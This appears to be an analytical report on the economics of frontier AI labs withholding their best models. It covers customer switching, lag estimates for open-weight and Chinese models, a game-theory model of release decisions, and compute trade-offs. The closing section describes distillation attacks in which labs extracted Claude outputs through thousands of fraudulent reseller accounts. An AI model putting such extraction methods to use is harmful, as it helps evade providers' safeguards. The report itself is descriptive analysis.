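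Customers had behaved differently a year earlier. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers. It found that within a month of Claude 4 Sonnet's release, 45% of Anthropic's users were using it, while the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 16%. Menlo concluded that builders consistently choose frontier models over cheaper ones.

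The choice rule can explain both results. *State of AI* reports that customers on OpenRouter paid $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and $1.96 for the previous version. Because the prices were nearly the same, even a small improvement justified an upgrade. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, so it was worth buying only for tasks where the improvement justified the higher price. Customers may want the best model at a given price but be unwilling to pay much more for the best model overall.

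Customers do use some of their savings to buy better models. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a German newsletter, quotes a finding from the journal version of Demirer and colleagues' research that the token-weighted median intelligence score of models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A lab could not expect customers to stay happy with the same model for years, even if few of them bought the newest one the day it came out.

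### Routing and Chinese models

Many customers now mix strong and cheap models, much as in the bug example. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume users use more than 30 models on average. In July, the average price paid per token on the gateway fell 13.6%. It would have stayed almost level if customers had kept June's mix of models, so nearly all of the fall came from customers sending more work to cheaper models.

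Some companies have made cheaper models the default for all staff. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that Opus, Fable and Sol accounted for 45% of the tokens that businesses used in early September. More than half of the tokens therefore went to models below the labs' top tiers. The top-tier share had fallen from a peak of 53% in August, but it was still higher than at the start of July, so the fall is too brief to establish a trend.

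American businesses are adopting Chinese and other open-weight models more slowly than the gateway figures suggest. Ramp estimates adoption by counting businesses that pay for platforms offering access to these models. Among businesses that spend on AI, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) puts the share at 4.5% in January and 5.8% in June, and the later report puts it at 6.4% in August. Some of those businesses may not use open-weight models, since the platforms also sell closed ones, but the count also misses companies that download a model and run it on their own hardware.

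The businesses that use these platforms are among the heaviest buyers of AI. Their median spending in June was $248 per employee, 23 times that of the typical business that spends on AI, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Most seem to be adding cheap models to what they already use. But Taboga mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

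The top 1% of businesses bring in the vast majority of the labs' enterprise revenue, according to Ramp, so the decisions of these heavy users matter a great deal. The median firm in that group spent $7,205 per employee in August, 9.7% less than in July. Summer holidays may explain some of the drop, but these firms also have the most to gain from working out which tasks need an expensive model, and they can afford engineers to do it.

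### Habit, contracts and integration

Sending a request to a different model takes very little work. On Vercel's gateway, a customer changes one line of code. Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, calls the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models minimal. Yet only 11% of the builders in Menlo's 2025 survey had changed supplier in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had not switched models.

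Taboga describes several reasons why customers stay with their supplier. Companies write prompts and tests to suit one model's behaviour, connect it to their own software and decide what it may access. Banks and hospitals also need a supplier that accepts legal liability and can say where it keeps their data. Customers who switch to a better model elsewhere have to do all this again, so in the choice rule they add the switching cost to the new model's price. The added cost per bug fix is much lower for a customer who needs a million fixes than for one who needs a hundred.

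Old versions of a model can remain in use for the same reasons. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, found that customers were still using older versions alongside newer ones. It suggests that once a version has passed a company's own tests, it becomes a safe baseline. The study covered a single period, so it can't show how long customers stay with an old version.

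Large companies seem especially reluctant to move. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Of those surveyed, 65% preferred established suppliers when these offered a suitable product. Many OpenAI customers still used earlier models because they "work well enough", while 75% of Anthropic's customers had its newest models in production. Anthropic had won many of those customers recently, largely for coding, whereas OpenAI's customers had often chosen their models early for uses such as customer support.

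Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share of spending on AI models at about 56% among companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Half a year earlier, Menlo had found that Anthropic led OpenAI by 32% to 25% in business use. Each survey was run by an investor in the company it put ahead, but both results can be right, because Menlo measured usage rather than spending and included startups.

Customers are less loyal to a particular model than to a supplier. *State of AI*, by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, grouped users by the month they started using a model and tracked how many stayed. Even in the best groups, such as the first users of Claude 4 Sonnet, only about 40% remained after five months. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no loyal groups, which *State of AI* suggests was because neither was ever the first to solve a valuable problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high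 usage at about 15 cents per million tokens, so a model that starts out behind the frontier can attract plenty of work without keeping customers for long.

More customers now have a second supplier. Kharazian (2026) reports that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, twice the share a year earlier, and 81% of the companies in Wang and colleagues' survey used or tested at least three families of models. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms on OpenRouter still concentrated their use on one model, but a company with two contracts can move work between them without telling either supplier. On Vercel's gateway, three in five of the larger teams changed at least a quarter of their mix of models between June and July.

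Private subscribers may be no more loyal than businesses. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of chatbot users, 43.5% of 69 paying ChatGPT subscribers said they would keep their plan after a 25% price rise. About a fifth said they would move to a competitor. People often do less than they say they will in surveys like this, so fewer would probably leave.

### What a lab could keep without the top public model

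The answer depends on whether a rival sells something better. In June 2026, restrictions briefly forced Anthropic to do without its best model when no rival had an obvious replacement. In Taboga's comparison, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored clearly above Opus 4.8, and OpenAI did not launch GPT-5.6 until July. Anthropic still took more than 60% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June. Hammond reports that the restrictions slowed its revenue growth, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

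Fable 5 made up about 11% of Anthropic's revenue from businesses in Ramp's data and about 20% on Vercel's gateway, which gives a rough estimate of this loss. If all of that work had gone to competitors, Anthropic would have kept 80% to 89% of its sales. If it had all moved to an Opus model at half the price, with the same number of tokens, Anthropic would have kept 90% to 94%. A lab whose second-best model is still competitive could therefore expect to keep 80% to 94% of its sales at first. It would also miss out on new uses that only the best model makes possible, which these estimates can't measure.

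A lab would lose much more if a rival sold a clearly better model. The nearest example is OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, although it was never far behind for long. In Menlo's surveys, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. Willison (2024) quotes Menlo's figure of 34% for 2024, when some companies were moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Sonnet was the best model available. Losing half its share in about eighteen months is equivalent to keeping 63% of it each year.

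Growth in the market could offset much of that loss. The large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed expected to increase their spending on AI models by about 65% in 2026. A lab that kept 63% of its share in a market growing that fast would have about the same revenue after a year, while its competitors' revenue grew.

Customers do not always have to leave one supplier to join another. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Anthropic quadrupled its share of American businesses in the year to April 2026, while OpenAI's share hardly changed. By then, 34.4% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). These figures measure how many businesses pay each company, not how much they spend, so OpenAI could have kept almost all its customers and still lost much of their new spending.

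It seems reasonable to guess that a lab that is clearly behind would keep half to two-thirds of its share of spending after a year. Large companies with finished customer-support systems would probably stay longer. The guess is most likely to be too high for coding, where better models save the most money. heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that in Menlo's 2025 survey, 61% cited performance as a reason for changing supplier and only 36% cited price, so a trailing lab could not rely on discounts to win these customers back.

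## How close are rivals, and how long can a leader hold back?

A lab can sell a weaker model than the one its staff use and still have the best product on the market. If the lab's best product trails its internal model by G months, and the best rival product trails that same internal model by R months, the lab's product is the best on sale only while G is smaller than R.

Suppose R is 4. With G = 3, the lab's product is one month ahead of the best rival product. With G = 6, it is two months behind, so the lab starts to lose customers and can't charge the rest as much. Epoch AI found that the top score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 a month. At that pace, the one-month lead is about 1.2 points and the two-month deficit about 2.3. Both are small compared with the uncertainty range for a recent model's score, which is often about ten points wide.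 If G slowly grew larger than R, the lab would probably lose customers gradually, as they noticed the difference in their own work.

How long a leader can hold back its best model depends partly on how long its closest rivals hold back theirs. If a rival's internal model is D months behind the leader's, and the rival's product is H months behind its own internal model, then the rival's product is R = D + H months behind the leader's internal model. If D = 1 and H = 3, then R = 4, and a leader whose product is three months behind its own internal model (G = 3) has the best product. If the rival then releases its best model, R drops to 1, and the leader's product is two months behind the rival's.

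### Open-weight and Chinese models

Researchers have measured the lag of open-weight models in several ways, with quite different results.

| Comparison | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, January to May 2026 | ECI, near-ties count as level | 4 |
| Open-weight behind closed, January to May 2026 | ECI, higher score required | 6 |
| Open-weight behind closed, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
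| Open-weight behind closed, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed, June 2026 | AISI's cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 behind closed, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese behind American, average since 2023 | ECI | 7 |

Epoch AI got the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. A model can pass that test while probably still being weaker. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points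 (90% interval 7 to 11) doesn't depend on which test is used. At 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, so the six-month figure looks closer to the truth.

On private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, open-weight models do worse. Epoch AI suggests this is because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. The estimate of eight to ten months draws on about 110 comparisons across 17 public and private benchmarks. Each comparison measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, whose faults can lower the scores. Even so, it is probably the better guide to the lag on customers' own work, which developers also can't train on directly.

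It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. The private and public comparisons both show it growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and had since fallen to two to three and a half months. That estimate used the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

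Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. These percentages don't translate into months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

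Cybersecurity deserves separate treatment because it is where Anthropic held Mythos Preview back. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the network attack as one released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded, and no open-weight model had yet repeated those jumps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so the lag may have grown,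 although the tests were different.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that in May Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate was about cybersecurity, not general ability, so the release doesn't refute it. Kimi K3 also beat Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks, all chosen by Moonshot, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

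### The leading labs

Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to each other than to these rivals. Epoch AI measured how long each model held the top score on the ECI. GPT-4 held it for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models have led since, each for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks. These figures understate how long a company stays ahead, because some models lost the lead to a newer model from the same lab, as OpenAI's o3-pro did to GPT-5. Some changes in the lead were also too small to be statistically meaningful.

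OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level in early September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found the order reversed on software benchmarks, with 167 for Fable 5.1 and 164 for Astra. Artificial Analysis had the two models tied at 53 on its index that month, five points ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Meta ranked third among labs, and Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Google seventh, behind SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai.

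Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 11 November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the ECI. It scored eight points above GPT-6 Astra, a lead as large as the average gap between open-weight and closed models in the spring. At the old pace, eight points would represent seven months of progress, but Astra was only about two months old, so progress had become too fast for the old conversion from points to months.

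OpenAI responded within days. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the new GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, behind only Fable 5.2 and five points above its predecessor. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, which put Google in third place, up from seventh less than eleven weeks earlier. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different benchmark, which covers work such as chip design, finance and law. A lab can be two months ahead on one kind of work and behind on another, so R will be different for its customers in each field.

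Anthropic's and OpenAI's products seem to have been about one to three months apart in 2026. Google can probably close a gap of that size with one good release. Meta was a little further back in September, when Artificial Analysis last compared it directly with both leaders.

### What comparisons of products can't show

These figures all compare released models, so they give the gap between two products, R − G, not R. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind a closed lab's product, and that product is three months behind the lab's internal model. Then R is seven months, and anyone who read the published four months as R would underestimate the lab's lead by three months.

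For a lab deciding whether to wait longer, the gap between products is the more useful number, since it is how much longer the lab could wait without falling behind if rivals carried on as before. The lab knows its own G and can work out R by adding the two, but it can't see how much its rivals are withholding. If OpenAI's product is two months behind Anthropic's, but OpenAI has an internal model three months ahead of its own product, OpenAI could take a one-month lead at any time, and Anthropic would see no warning in the published scores.

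Published gaps are smaller than the real ones when the leader withholds its strongest models, and the leader looks safer than it is when rivals withhold theirs. Both were probably happening in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI had each published loss figures for internal models stronger than their best products.

### Releasing as a game between two labs

Game theory gives a way to work out when competition forces a release. Suppose labs A and B each have an equally good new model, and each must decide whether to sell it or keep it for internal use. Four quantities matter:

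- g is the extra income each lab earns if both release.
- w is the further income a lab takes from its rival by releasing alone.
- l is what a lab loses if it withholds while its rival releases.
- h is the value of withholding, for example because it frees chips for research and stops rivals from copying the model.

The table uses invented values in billions of dollars a month, with g = 1, w = 4, l = 4 and h = 3.

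| | B releases | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 5, B gets −1 |
| A withholds | A gets −1, B gets 5 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Whatever B does, A does better by releasing. A gets 1 rather than −1 if B releases, and 5 rather than 3 if B withholds. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had withheld. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In general, releasing is the best reply to a release when h < g + l, and the best reply to withholding when h < g + w.

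Both labs withhold if h is large enough. If h = 6 and B withholds, A gets 6 by withholding and 5 by releasing. Withholding is also better for A if B releases. A lab might value withholding this highly if the model greatly speeds up its research, or if it fears what customers would do with the model.

Both labs can also withhold if releasing alone gains little. If h stays at 3 but w is 1, perhaps because customers are slow to change supplier, releasing alone brings in 2, less than the 3 from withholding together. But a lab that withholds while its rival releases still gets −1, so it has to follow any release. Each lab then withholds only as long as it expects the other to do the same, and the arrangement can end as soon as either announces a release.

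Speed of response has a similar effect. A lab that releases alone keeps its advantage only until its rival releases too. If the rival takes t months to respond and the new models stay valuable for N months, going first pays when

t × w > N × (h − g)

With the values in the table, t must therefore be more than half of N. If models stay valuable for four months, releasing first is worthwhile only when the rival needs more than two months to respond. Two labs that each have a finished model in reserve could therefore hold back more easily than two labs that don't, since neither would gain much by releasing first. Releases are public, so each lab would know at once if the other had released. This reasoning no longer holds if both labs know when the models will lose their value, because each then wants to release just before the other does.

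### What an outsider changes

If a third lab releases whatever it has, and its products take k billion a month from each leader while both withhold, the leaders get h − k each instead of h. Withholding together is then better than releasing together only if k is less than h − g, which is 2 in the example. With k = 3, the leaders would get nothing if both withheld and 1 billion a month each if both released, so even a binding agreement to hold back would leave both worse off than releasing.

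The size of k depends on how close the outsider is. If both leaders stopped improving their products, open-weight models would catch up in about four to six months on Epoch AI's figures, or eight to ten on private benchmarks. But the leaders can keep releasing models that trail their internal ones by a steady G months, and their products will stay ahead as long as G is less than the outsider's R. An outsider therefore limits how far the leaders' products can trail their internal models, but doesn't necessarily force them to sell their best.

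Many companies could release a strong model even if two or three leaders agreed to hold back. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese labs, any of which might release a good model next. Other American companies could do the same. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had released a model scoring above 50 on the then-current Artificial Analysis index. Six weeks later, Z.ai, SpaceXAI, Meta and Moonshot had too (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). An understanding between the leaders to hold back would have had to include all of them. A voluntary White House scheme for reviewing frontier models before release reportedly did not cover open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

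But outsiders also depend on the leaders. SemiAnalysis argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A frontier lab deploys an advance, and other labs catch up by working out what it did, partly by distilling its models. If the leaders stopped selling their best models, the others would have less to study and copy. They also have far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Withholding could therefore make R longer, and a leader that assumed rivals would keep up their present pace regardless would underestimate how long it could wait.

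### Do rivals' launches hasten releases?

Sam Altman gave the clearest statement of the pressure after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, when he wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had already planned to do so around then, so the remark is better evidence of how Altman saw the competition than of a change to the release date.

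In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on the ECI. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 23 days later, and it scored within half a point of Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody can train a frontier model from scratch in 23 days, so OpenAI must have had most of GPT-5.2 ready when Google launched. That fits with OpenAI holding a model in reserve, but it doesn't establish that Google's launch brought the release forward. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, the same interval as between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, so the timing was normal for OpenAI.

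Launches have also bunched together. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart in September. This could be coincidence. From November 2025 to early September 2026, each lab released about seven leading models, with OpenAI's on average 49 days apart. If Anthropic had picked its dates at random, there would have been about a 15% chance that at least two of its seven releases fell within two days of an OpenAI launch. Other factors, such as new chips or government decisions, can also cause bunching. The dates are consistent with labs timing their announcements against each other, but they are weak evidence that competition makes labs release models much sooner than they otherwise would.

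Mythos Preview is a better test because both G and a possible R are known. Anthropic's staff had it from 24 February, fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's first internal use. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 score within a point of each other on the ECI. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5 in general, as Anthropic's own index suggests, R was about eight weeks and Anthropic held back for longer. Meanwhile, it sold Opus 4.7, five points below GPT-5.5 Pro, and then Opus 4.8, three points below.

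Anthropic still took most of the spending on Vercel's gateway in those seven weeks, when it should have been losing customers under the simple rule. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 forced it to release Fable 5 early. This may be because the ordinary GPT-5.5 was only two points ahead of Opus 4.7 and level with Opus 4.8. The ECI may also have understated Anthropic's models on the work its customers cared about. On the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, Fable 5 launched nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model, and no rival came close until GPT-5.6 Sol in July. By that measure R was more than four months, and Anthropic had stayed within its limit. The two indices lead to opposite conclusions about the same fifteen weeks, so a lab could hardly use either to calculate a safe delay in advance.

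### Summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, both leaders had models that the public couldn't buy. This first happened for a few days at the end of June, when neither company's newest flagship was on general sale, and it was not really their choice. Export controls kept Fable 5 off the market until 1 July, and OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but did not launch it generally until 9 July.

Z.ai, an outsider, did benefit. It had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the government's unpredictable handling of access to Fable and Sol encouraged companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was still more than five points behind Opus 4.8 on the ECI, but it gained customers partly because nobody could take it away from them, so k can start to rise well before an outsider catches up. However, few of Anthropic's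 customers left, and the low prices of Chinese models would have attracted buyers anyway.

Competition was much stronger in July. GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 came within three. Anthropic still kept Model 2 for its own staff. On 24 July it launched the cheaper Opus 5 instead, which let it meet much of the competition on price.

OpenAI was also using a stronger model than it sold. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and to everyone else over the following days. At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. So for some weeks of the summer, both labs likely had better models than their customers did, and neither released them. According to Epoch AI's *Models*, none of the ten highest-scoring models in early September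 had come out between 24 July and 1 September.

This 39-day pause fits ordinary development as well as it fits the outcome in which two labs with models in reserve both withhold them. It was shorter than the typical seven weeks between changes at the top of the ECI, and OpenAI may have spent August testing Astra. The pause ended when Fable 5.1 and Astra launched two days apart, too close together for either lab to have prepared its release in response to the other's. Anthropic's handling of Model 2 is stronger evidence that a lab can withhold under pressure. By September, Anthropic had lost first place on the ECI and still had not announced any plan to sell that model.

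## What does a lab gain by keeping its best model in house?

Anthropic's decision to keep Model 2 for its own staff suggests that a lab can see some value in not selling a model. But a lab can still use a model it sells, so the model's usefulness to researchers isn't by itself a reason to keep it private. The gains have to come from freeing the chips that would otherwise serve customers and from denying rivals the model's help. A lab might also earn more by selling what the model makes than by selling access to it.

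### Chips for customers or for research

Suppose a lab has K chip-hours and uses x of them to serve customers. Serving brings in R(x), and the remaining chip-hours produce research worth V(K − x). The total is largest when

R′(x) = V′(K − x)

The lab should allocate chip-hours to customers until the last one is worth as much in revenue as it would be in research. If the last chip-hour used to serve customers brings in $3 but would have produced $5 worth of research, the lab is allocating too many chip-hours to customers.

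OpenAI has moved towards serving customers. In 2024 it spent $1.8 billion on inference and $4 billion to $5 billion on research and training, according to two analyses by Epoch AI, so customers got between a quarter and a third of its computing. Epoch AI estimates that only 9.6% of the research and training money went on final training runs. Most of the rest paid for experiments, so a chip taken from customers would probably have been used for more experiments.

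By late 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing spending went to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference during GPT-5's lifetime, from August to December. OpenAI's computing budget for the whole year was roughly $17 billion, a third of the $50 billion that Epoch AI gives for 2026. If spending grew steadily at that pace, a little over $7 billion of it fell in GPT-5's four months. This calculation is rough because it combines several estimates, but the shift since 2024 is large enough that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal. Smaller labs can divide their computing very differently. In Epoch AI figures reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), research computing made up 58% of all Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025, and all computing made up at most 70%, so research accounted for at least four-fifths of its computing spending.

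OpenAI's revenue during GPT-5's lifetime was $6 billion, or $1.50 per dollar of inference, averaged over paying and free users. Another dollar of inference would bring in as much only if customers were already waiting to buy more at the current price. Otherwise the lab has to cut its price to sell more, so it earns less on the tokens it was already selling. With a constant price elasticity ε, the revenue from another dollar of inference is the average multiplied by (1 − 1/|ε|).

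| Situation | Extra revenue from another $1 of serving |
|---|---|
| Customers are waiting at the current price | $1.50 |
| The lab must cut its price, elasticity −2 | $0.75 |
| The lab must cut its price, elasticity −1.11 | $0.15 |

The last row uses the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found for companies hosting open-weight models, and the −2 is illustrative. A lab in either of the lower rows should move chips to research even if the research is worth only what the chips cost.

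For much of 2026, the top row was closer to the truth. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending of nearly $700 billion by the largest data-centre companies would not buy enough computing to meet demand. In June, Bogaart and colleagues described estimates by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Scarcity raises the value of a chip-hour for both research and sales, so scarce chips, often given as a reason to withhold a model, favour research only if its value rises faster.

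Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much an extra hour of chip time was worth to it. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). This included $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost considerably more than the same capacity under a long contract. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames these purchases for turning a $974 million operating profit into a loss. Anthropic was thus willing to pay well above its usual price for more chips, and each chip it took away from customers would have saved it that higher price. This makes a cheap, popular model less profitable to serve than the company's average costs suggest.

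### What a researcher's tokens are worth

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The median had been $14 in late March and just over $600 by mid-August, according to Tunguz. The heaviest users used about $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

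At GPT-5's ratio of revenue to inference costs, the $2,400 of tokens one researcher uses in a day takes about $1,600 of computing. If a chip costs $2 an hour, that is 800 chip-hours, or about 33 chips running day and night. This use costs OpenAI $2,400 a day in lost sales if customers would have bought those tokens, and otherwise only the $1,600 of computing.

If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 for each of 250 working days, using the tokens in house is worth more than selling them once they make the researcher at least 60% more productive. That seems achievable but hasn't been established. In OpenAI's September report of the same name, the research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, but an hour of an agent's time may produce much less than an hour of a person's. In October, agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research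 tasks without help. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models (25%). OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than such figures imply, because work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

Measuring the gain by researchers' pay could also understate it, because researchers decide how to use billions of dollars' worth of chips. A model that helps them choose better experiments could be worth far more than the time it saves them. One person Field and colleagues interviewed put the return much higher, guessing that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries.

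At the median of $2,400 a day, every thousand researchers account for $600 million of use a year, just over 1% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. At that level, staff hardly compete with customers for computing. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the value of researchers' use was doubling roughly every month. Five more doublings would bring it to about $19 billion a year per thousand researchers, and the lab would have to choose between staff and customers. Growth that fast can't last long, and cheaper tokens would soften the effect, but the trade-off could still become serious within a year.

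An episode at OpenAI suggests that a lab serving fewer customers would use the freed chips for research rather than leave them idle. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that total use in these workloads fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. However, the episode covers one week and one kind of training, and it doesn't show how valuable the replacement experiments were.

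### Why hold back the best model in particular?

A lab short of chips could sell less of any model. Holding back the strongest one makes sense only if it earns less per chip-hour than the alternatives. If model A sells for p_A per token and uses h_A chip-hours per token, the lab should serve A instead of B when

p_A / h_A > p_B / h_B

*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) notes that Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6. It infers that Mythos needed far more hardware to run, and that restricting access would let Anthropic add customers only as capacity allowed. But if Mythos took less than five times as much chip time per token, Anthropic would have earned more per chip-hour from it than from Opus, and a shortage of chips would have been a reason to sell it. The price is also a poor guide to how much hardware Mythos needed.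 By June, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, which was about as capable as Mythos, for only twice the price of its current Opus model.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how many chips each model needs. But the formula shows why a lab might prefer to sell a small distilled model. If that model needs a tenth of the chips its teacher does and sells for a third of the price, it earns more than three times as much per chip-hour, and the lab can use the chips that would have served the teacher for research.

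A chip shortage explains why a lab would delay releasing a model better than why it would never release it. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A model that is too expensive to serve widely in April may be affordable by autumn, unless research needs have grown just as fast. Anthropic seems to expect its research needs to keep growing. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, its core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

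### What rivals can take from a public model

A rival can use a public model to speed up its research, or train its own model on the public model's answers. Anthropic tried to prevent the first with the filter that stops Fable 5 from helping with pretraining, and has described the second in some detail.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary requests.

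| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced training data of a kind that makers of proprietary models try to hide. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could guide the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's own model. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still copying Claude. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rival this quick can start copying a model almost as soon as it is released, but it can't query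 a model that is never sold.

Anthropic identified the labs from account data, payment patterns and internet addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed the identification. Its evidence that the copying took place is fairly strong. Its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much less well supported, because it published no comparison of a Chinese model trained with Claude's answers and one trained without them. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that they look less effective than they are when copying lets Chinese labs catch up.

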